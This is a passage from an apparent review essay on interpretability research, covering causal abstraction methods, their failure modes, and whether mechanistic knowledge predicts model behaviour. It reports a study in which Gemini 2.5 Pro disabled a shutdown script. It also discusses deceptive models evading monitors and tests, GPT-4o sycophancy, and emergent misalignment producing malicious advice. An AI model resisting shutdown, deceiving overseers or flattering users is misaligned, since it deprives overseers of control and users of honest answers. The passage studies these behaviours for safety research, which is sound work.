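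So the argument needs Woodward's version, along with some assurance that the answers stay correct in untested conditions. That assurance is important because a model might switch to a different mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, as the spring does under too much weight. Someone also has to think of the right question to ask, though a good explanation may suggest it, as it would have for the bank.

### Accuracy without understanding

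Medicine gives us a reason to doubt that understanding should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both because they help patients. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that we should treat AI in medicine the same way. If careful testing shows that a diagnostic system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, he thinks it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate system just because doctors can follow its reasoning.

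London adds that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong. In one famous example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign in these patients. The reasoning seemed sound, but in 1989 a large trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs were more likely to die than patients taking a placebo. Doctors discovered the harm only by comparing the number of deaths in each group.

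This is a strong argument for testing, and I don't think any serious advocate of interpretability wants to replace trials with theories. But the argument works best for narrow tools. We can learn about aspirin from a trial because the patients in it resemble later patients, and because aspirin acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

For a system that reads chest X-rays, proven accuracy may well matter more than an explanation. A good record on last month's tasks is much less reassuring for a general-purpose agent with access to a company's servers, because the agent constantly faces new kinds of tasks and may behave differently if it recognises a test.

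In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want explanations as a means to something else, such as assurance that a system doesn't discriminate, and that there are often more direct ways to get it. An auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare its decisions for similar applicants from different groups without knowing anything about the model's internals. This works if the auditor knows what to look for, but it is less help in finding faults that nobody suspects.

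### Why one reliable method may be too much to hope for

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable. The reasoning is attractive, because a deceptive system can easily say the right things but would presumably find it much harder to fake its own internal computation. In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda explained why he had changed his mind. (Amodei had called interpretability a realistic path to safety, which is a weaker claim than calling it the only one.)

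Nanda thinks that advocates hold other methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Both testing a model and looking inside it can miss deception. Interpretability tools describe a model's activations only approximately, and researchers can't easily prove that something is absent. They would learn something important if they found a mechanism for deception, but if they found none, they might have missed it. It isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be confident that it isn't deceptive.

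One possible reply is that developers could run only the part of the model they understand and discard the rest. If the remaining part still worked well, the discarded part could not contain anything dangerous. But researchers can mislabel the parts they keep, and thousands of components that each look harmless might do something unexpected together.

Nanda concludes that no current method, whether it looks inside the model or not, is likely to make a superintelligent system highly reliable, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommends combining several imperfect methods. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning, another reads its activations, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions (10% × 10%) will get past both, but if they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. Interpretability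 is valuable in such a combination because it may catch what other methods miss, even if it isn't especially accurate by itself.

Nanda also thought in 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought was probably a better first choice than studying its activations. That advice looks weaker now. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of the reasoning that matters, the case for studying their internals gets stronger, but the tools for doing so don't become more reliable.

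### From full understanding to measurable tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer entire networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, but incomplete understanding has already proved useful. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety and looks for a "proxy task", a smaller problem on today's models that gives a clear measure of success. It tries the simplest method first, even if that doesn't involve looking inside the model.

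The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. Its researchers spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what an improvement meant or how good a score had to be. Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more once they tested whether the tools helped with particular tasks.

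A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the new approach works. The researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like an attempt to save itself. They then told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, and it complied every time.

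This is a causal explanation of the kind Woodward describes. The researchers changed only the instruction and found out what the model would have done if the instruction had been clearer. They did this without looking at any activations. The study supports the idea that understanding helps people predict behaviour, but it also shows that they can sometimes get that understanding with less work than studying the network's internals would take.

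Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will produce many small successes and no deep understanding. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have done badly if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could still reduce the risk from AI substantially. The computer scientist David Bau also defends research driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful.

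Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some researchers to continue it. But they think too many people already prefer it because it is more fun. They also recognise that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models which write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such models but fail on a model that lied without writing this.

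The pragmatic approach makes it easier to gain useful knowledge in time, because it requires much less knowledge. But it supports a more modest conclusion than Amodei's, because researchers who understand only the parts of a model that help with particular problems can't promise a scan that will find most other problems.

### Whether other methods do the job better

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a broader attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and argued that for nearly all of them, some other method would probably work better. He also warned that understanding models better could help companies build more powerful ones, which would make the race that worries Amodei harder to win.

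In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against several objections. He replies to people who think neural networks are too complicated to understand that biologists study even harder systems and don't give up. Networks are in some ways easier to study than a living brain, since researchers can read every activation and repeat an experiment exactly. But Potts also describes networks as systems "we designed and built ourselves", which is only partly true, because nobody wrote the rules that the networks follow.

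Potts offers a list of examples to people who say that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013, two researchers designed a better image classifier using a method that showed which parts of an image influenced a network. More recently, the study of induction heads, components that help language models continue patterns they have already seen, led to better designs for another type of model. These examples show that studying networks can help engineers improve them, but engineers can improve a network without being able to predict how it will behave in new conditions.

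On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. His example is a version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without finding what inside the model had caused it. In August 2025, Potts said he still had no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

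Anthropic's use of interpretability in its recent system cards may be the start of the success story that Potts lacked. It also makes Segerie's argument harder to apply to every case, because investigators now choose these methods for some jobs even though others are available. Experiments would have to test whether the methods find things that less resource-intensive ones would have missed.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) think researchers should ask this question much more often. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They complain that researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful for anything, and often compare interpretability methods only with one another. They think a method for changing a model's behaviour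 should also be compared with writing a better prompt. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

They nevertheless make a stronger claim for interpretability than Amodei does. They argue that alignment is about what a model is really aiming at, so nobody can fully establish it by observing behaviour alone. This may be true, but Nanda's objection applies here too, since looking inside the model may not fully establish it either. They also argue, more practically, that tests can reveal a failure without revealing its cause, and that even partial knowledge of the cause can rule out some fixes and suggest others.

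The people meant to use this knowledge also need different things from it. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features and has little use for a list of influential pixels. A developer trying to fix a fault gets little help from learning that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Regulators may have the hardest job, because they would want credible evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Researchers mostly can't provide this yet, even for models whose weights anyone can download.

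## How a causal model of a network is built and tested

Writing down a simple account of how a network might do a task is much easier than checking that the network really works that way. To check, researchers usually treat the account as a causal model, change something inside the network, and see whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. If the causal model passes this test for every such change, it correctly summarises the network, and researchers call the relation between the two causal abstraction.

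### Two ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tried this on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it a price range and a price, and told it to say yes only if the price was within the range. Suppose the question is whether an item costs between 5 and 10 dollars. A network could answer it using two intermediate variables:

- Above, which is true if the price is more than 5.
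- Below, which is true if the price is less than 10.

It would then output "yes" if both are true. It could also calculate the midpoint of the range, 7.50, and check whether the price is within 2.50 of it. These two methods give the same answer for every price, so nobody can tell from correct answers alone which one Alpaca uses, if it uses either.

To find out, researchers look inside:

1. They propose a causal model, such as the one with Above and Below.
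2. They find the part of the network's activations that carries each variable.
3. They run the network on two prompts, called the base and the source. They copy the part that carries one variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. They check whether the network's answer matches the causal model's answer after the same swap.

The swap in step 3 is called an interchange intervention.

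### One swap with actual numbers

Let the base be an item that costs 12 dollars and the source an item that costs 3 dollars.

| Run | Above 5? | Below 10? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $12 | True | False | No |
| Source, $3 | False | True | No |
| Base, with Below copied from the source | True | True | Yes |

The right answer to both prompts is "no", but if the causal model is correct, the network should output "yes" after the swap, even though the amount in its prompt is still 12 dollars. This makes the test demanding, because copying the source's final answer into the base run could not produce a "yes".

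A single unit in the network probably won't carry Below by itself. Imagine a layer with only two units, whose activations are a and b. Suppose that the later layers use two weighted sums of them, and that a positive sum means "true":

Below = 0.6a + 0.8b

Above = 0.8a − 0.6b

If the base run gives activations of (1, −7), then Below is −5 and Above is 5. If the source run gives (−1, 7), then Below is 5 and Above is −5. The formula for the swap is:

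new = (I − QᵀQ) × base + QᵀQ × source

The rows of Q are the directions that carry the variable, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying a list of activations by QᵀQ keeps only the part along those directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. The formula therefore takes Below from the source and the rest from the base.

Here Q has a single row, (0.6, 0.8). The source is 10 higher than the base along this direction, so the swap adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to the base, which gives (7, 1). Above and Below are now both 5, and the network outputs "yes".

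Copying one unit at a time would not have revealed this. Copying only a gives (−1, −7) and copying only b gives (1, 7), and the answer is still "no" in both cases. Someone who tested the units separately might conclude that the network has no Below variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation:

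τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

An intervention i on the network L has a matching intervention ω(i) on the causal model H, and τ translates the network's activations into the causal model's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as running the causal model with the matching intervention. Israeli and Goldenfeld used a similar standard for their cellular automata, but without interventions.

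### Learning where a variable is

Alpaca represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer, so nobody can find Q by guessing. Geiger and other researchers developed Distributed Alignment Search, which learns Q from examples. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use the variables this method finds to forecast a model's errors. They report that it has been the most accurate method on benchmarks for locating variables.

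The researchers collect many pairs of prompts and use the causal model to work out the answer that each swap should give. They start with random directions and adjust them step by step to make those answers more probable. The network's own weights don't change. The search minimises:

loss(Q) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_Q(yᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, yᵢ is the causal model's answer for pair i, and p_Q(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives that answer after a swap along the directions in Q. A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

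In the original method, researchers choose the number of directions themselves. Wu and colleagues developed a version that learns the number as well, and found that each variable needed only 5–10% of the available space. Their search adjusts a matrix with 16.8 million entries, so there are many ways for it to produce the expected answers by chance.

### Scoring a batch of swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model agree:

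IIA = (number of swaps with matching answers) / (total number of swaps)

Suppose researchers try 100 swaps on prompts that they didn't use in the search.

| Causal model's prediction | Swaps | Network agrees |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | 40 | 33 |
| The answer stays the same | 60 | 57 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The accuracy is 0.90, but this means little without a baseline. If the network answers every prompt correctly when left alone, an intervention that did nothing would score 0.60. If the causal model had predicted a change in only 10 of the 100 swaps, the same intervention would have scored 0.90.

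Wu and colleagues used random directions as their baseline. They tested four causal models of the price task, all of which would answer every question correctly:

| Causal model | Best accuracy | Accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Above only, with the rest worked out at the end | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Above and Below | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
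| The whole range as one variable | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the two models that check the boundaries did about as well as could be expected. The other two did only a little better than random directions. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the boundaries. They located the result of the check around the tenth layer, shortly after the price.

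They also tested whether the directions still worked in new conditions. Directions learned with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. For the model with both variables, the score fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". This is fairly strong evidence that the directions carry something like a general comparison of prices.

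A low score is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues point out that the search can miss a variable if the network represents it in a more complicated way, and that it can only test causal models that somebody has thought of.

### Tracing circuits without a prior guess

Researchers without a causal model in mind can start from the network's own activity, often from the features that sparse autoencoders find. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described one such method, circuit tracing, in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to replace part of every layer of a language model. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They drew these contributions as a graph, removed the weakest connections and grouped related features by hand. The chain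 from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" that Amodei described came from such a graph.

A graph of this kind is still a hypothesis because it describes the stand-in, not the original network. The researchers therefore tested it by changing features in the original. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The stand-in chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. To make the two agree on a particular prompt, the researchers added a correction for what the features missed, which the graph leaves unexplained. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small part of the mechanism. Circuit tracing can find steps that nobody had thought to look for, but it often finds nothing useful.

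The features may also depend on the text that researchers used to find them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature linked to refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations, but that did not carry over when the same model was given ordinary web text.

### Different explanations with the same score

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass these tests. They trained networks so small that they could try every possible explanation of a given kind. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

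A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These methods have different intermediate variables, so each makes a different claim about what happens inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network. The researchers also started from the network and looked for circuits, meaning parts of it that could compute XOR by themselves. They found many, and each circuit had several consistent accounts of what its units were doing.

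Méloux and colleagues suggest that people might accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, even if it isn't the only one. This seems fine for XOR, because it has only four possible inputs and every explanation gets them all right. But a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so two explanations could agree on every tested prompt and disagree on the next one, as the income and postcode explanations did for the bank's loan model.

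*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests that large networks are especially prone to this because they often contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. These pathways also complicate ablation, in which researchers remove or neutralise one part of a network to see whether it matters. If the output doesn't change, the part may be irrelevant, or another pathway may have taken over.

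### When the mapping does the work

Distributed Alignment Search looks for variables along straight directions, so its mapping between activations and variables is linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if researchers allow any reversible mapping, however complicated.

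They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under a few other assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

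Because the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can in effect look up the prompt, compute Above or Below itself, and give the later layers whatever activations produce the required answer. The match would then mostly reflect the mapping, and researchers would learn almost nothing from it about how the network works.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the correct name, "Juana". The causal model's only variable was the order in which the names appeared. With non-linear mappings, untrained language models with random weights reached an accuracy of 100%.

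These mappings worked on test sentences that the search had not seen, as long as the names were familiar, but accuracy was low when the names were new. This suggests that the mappings had partly memorised the names, and that testing on new kinds of input can expose such failures.

An obvious solution is to allow only linear mappings. In the same experiments, their scores rose roughly in step with the model's real ability during training, as one would hope. But linear mappings miss anything that a network represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks sometimes do this. Geiger and colleagues accept that it happens in small networks trained for the purpose, but say that nobody has yet found a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a mapping may be.

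### Parasite features

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one meaningful variable.

A simplified version of their example has two units. One records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −5 for a man and 5 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The other controls the verb, with a negative value for "is" and a positive value for "are". "The man" gives (−5, −1) and "the woman" gives (5, −1), so the network correctly follows both with "is".

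Suppose a researcher proposes that the network uses plural verbs for women. The search might choose the direction halfway between the two units, about (0.71, 0.71). Copying the value along this direction from "the woman" to "the man" adds (5, 5) and gives (0, 4). The network then outputs "are", as the false causal model predicted. In Pythia-1B, a real language model, a slightly more flexible version of Distributed Alignment Search found a feature that let the subject's gender control the verb in this way.

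No sentence in the simplified example would naturally produce (0, 4), because the gender unit is always −5 or 5. This may be a common problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that three popular kinds of intervention, including Distributed Alignment Search, push activations away from the values a network normally produces.

A parasite feature can also support a plausible claim, unlike the one about women and plural verbs. Llama 3.1 8B, another language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which needs a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The standard search could not find directions that did this reliably, but the more flexible search could.

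Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two directions the search had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently didn't need these directions to add, although other parts of the network may have compensated. The model might still represent carrying elsewhere, in a form the search couldn't find.

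They also suggest examining the activations before any swap. If a network really uses a variable, prompts with different values of that variable should already have activations in regions that produce different outputs. In Pythia-1B, this was the case for prompts with singular and plural subjects. For the parasite features, the activations for all the prompts lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and only the swap moved them out of it.

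### Explanations of networks that know nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis of the scans, parts of its brain appeared to respond to human emotions. The analysis involved so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find plausible features in language models with random weights, and causal abstraction to find plausible causal models in random networks. When Wu and colleagues searched a random network, they got accuracies of up to 69% on the price task, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. They even found directions that made the network output "dog" or "give" instead of "yes" or "no". Unlike the directions in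 Alpaca, these scored 0% when the researchers changed the prompts.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the real network, then:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies do as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means the result would be unlikely if the network had learned nothing relevant in training. Even 20 copies can be enough to get p below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is then 1/21.

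The paper applies this test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But by this test, no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies of the model. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than those in the random copies.

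BERT may still encode sentiment despite this result. Even a network with random weights produces different activations for "wonderful" and "awful", so a probe can learn which words appear in good reviews. Above-chance accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it.

### Making the claims easier to refute

Published scores are often reported without their uncertainty. In the invented batch, 90 matches out of 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94, which accounts only for the random choice of pairs. Repeating the search from a different starting point may also give different directions. Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and reported the best result, because they wanted to know how good a match was possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how much results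 vary between runs and, where several explanations fit equally well, reporting all of them. Otherwise readers could mistake one of many possible explanations for the only one.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to make claims that a test could prove wrong. They imagine a model that translates into Spanish, and a set of sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine "el". The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model is probably biased, or it may respond to men. Both descriptions fit every sentence in the set, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse could rule one out.

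Geiger and colleagues accept the proof about unrestricted mappings. They even accept that a network matched in this way implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets people control the output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should also help people predict what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried, which is unlikely if the mapping has little to do with how the network itself works.

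This seems right, and the failure on new names supports it. But it matters how new the inputs are. The parasite features also worked on held-out test examples, because these were of the same kind as the examples used in the search. A harder test would be to learn the directions from prices in dollars and then try them on prices in Turkish lira.

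## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs

Huang and colleagues located the price variables in a language model using dollar prices, then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign and checked whether they could use those variables to identify the model's wrong answers. Their study, which included four other tasks, is probably the most direct evidence so far that knowing a mechanism helps people predict how a language model will do on unfamiliar inputs.

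### Five tasks and ten changes

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights. For each task, the researchers chose two changes that should not affect how to solve it but that lowered the model's accuracy.

| Task | Changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is within a range | Lira sign; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Find the name that appears only once | Chinese names; reworded question | 98% | 83%; 71% |
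| Give the country of a city | Another language; different examples in the prompt | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a false fifth option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| Obey an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded question | 97% | 96%; 92% |

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses the swaps from the previous section to check whether the model is using its usual mechanism on a new prompt. Suppose a new prompt says that Ana and Ben were at the school and that Ben decided to give a book to someone. The model answers "Ana", the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that language models do this task using a variable that records whether that name came first or second, so here the variable's value should be "first".

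The researchers copy the activations that carry this variable into a run on an old sentence, which the model has already answered correctly. In the old sentence, Carla and David were at the bank and Carla decided to give someone a pen, so the right answer was "David", the second name. If the copied activations really carry the value "first", the model should now answer "Carla". The researchers repeat the swap with several old sentences and calculate:

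score = (swaps that give the expected answer) / (total swaps)

A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new sentence is right. The reasoning is that this mechanism produced the model's correct answers to familiar prompts, so an answer produced without it is less trustworthy. The method can still fail if the variable has a clearly wrong value and the model's answer follows from it.

### How good the forecasts were

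Huang and colleagues measured the forecasts with AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher score in three of the four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

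They compared counterfactual simulation with two common alternatives. One was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt, whether or not those activations had any causal role. These are the results for seven of the ten changes, with the best version of each method:

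| Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cities, different examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam, false fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

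Across all ten, counterfactual simulation was best in eight and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also grew as the prompts became less familiar. Each city question came after two solved examples. When both examples were cities in Vietnam, the model got 89% of the questions right, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. When both were cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. This is what we would expect from Amodei's argument. Many features of the activations predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but only a few still did on unfamiliar ones, and those were mostly the ones with a causal effect on the answer.

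### Where the mechanism helped little

Counterfactual simulation helped much less on exam questions. With the ordinary format it scored 0.79, slightly below confidence at 0.81, and with the false fifth option it led by only 0.04. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law, but the only mechanism the researchers knew was the one for choosing among labelled options. Checking that mechanism can reveal that the model has lost track of which option is which, but not that it has misunderstood the subject.

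Sets of directions that did better at interchange interventions generally also did better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. But some activations in early layers passed nearly every swap and still predicted correctness badly, so passing the swap test doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes these values whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

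The method forecasts only whether an answer is right, and only after the model has processed the prompt. A hospital could use it to hold back a doubtful answer, but not to list next month's errors in advance. A practical advantage is that the method needs no examples of wrong answers, which are hard to collect when a system rarely fails.

### Patterns that predict a rule without supporting it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a case in which people could predict a model's behaviour without finding its causes.

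They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

- **Counting:** accept the string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()(". The string "))((" satisfies only the counting rule, so it shows which rule a model has learned, just as the nurse's application did for the bank.

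All the models got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On 1,000 new strings for which the rules disagreed, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 relied only on the first bracket. They could not have used that shortcut on familiar strings without getting many wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on.

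The researchers predicted which rule a model would follow by looking at how much weight its attention components, called heads, gave to each position in a string. Some heads weighted positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones differently from other positions. A model that follows the nesting rule has to track something like this. They looked for such heads using only familiar strings, then checked their predictions on the new ones.

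Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. But 32% of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

The researchers then removed the pattern by making every head spread its weight evenly. If the heads were helping to apply the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less often. This happened in models whose heads always gave more weight to the positions that break the rule. But models with heads that switched between those positions and the rest, depending on how the string ended, followed the rule more often, so those heads had been working against the rule that they predicted.

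Li and colleagues found a less dramatic result in 79 larger models trained to turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

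Some attention heads in these models put a lot of weight on the main clause's auxiliary. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of the models that followed the rule, 85% had such a head. Removing this attention pattern changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, and don't claim that they are common.

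### Does prediction require causal knowledge?

These results show that people can predict a network's behaviour from parts that do not cause it. The heads are like the barometer, which predicts storms without producing them. Whatever in training leads a model to the nesting rule apparently also tends to produce these heads.

But someone has to check whether such a pattern is reliable. Li and colleagues could do this because they had hundreds of similar models, all of which they could test on the new strings. A company about to release one large model has no such collection. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, but they also needed a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out.

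Patterns without a causal role may also stop predicting behaviour when conditions change. Li and colleagues tried predicting the rule from training settings alone, such as the number of layers. For new models trained with familiar settings, this did better than looking for the heads, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 against 0.85. For models trained with unfamiliar settings, its score fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the heads still gave 0.73. The heads were therefore the better predictor under unfamiliar settings, even though they sometimes worked against the rule and predicted it less well than before.

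Flattening the attention had large effects on how models handled new strings, but reduced accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings could easily have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

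Prediction doesn't require causal knowledge, but causal knowledge gives people a reason to expect a prediction to hold in new conditions, provided that the causes are the same there. Researchers also have to check whether they are the same, and an experiment on familiar data won't show that.

### A surprise that mattered for safety

Emergent misalignment is a more serious test than classifying strings of brackets with a small network, where mistakes harm nobody, because it involves malicious behaviour in commercial models and surprised researchers.

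In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, at rates from 2% to 50% depending on the prompts. The researchers found this by accident and had not expected it. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey also failed to predict it. The post is a second-hand account and gives little idea of how far off the experts were, but the researchers' own surprise also suggests that the result was hard to predict.

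The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on bad advice in any of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, just as it did when trained on insecure code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

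To find out why, they compared the model's activations before and after the extra training:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features.
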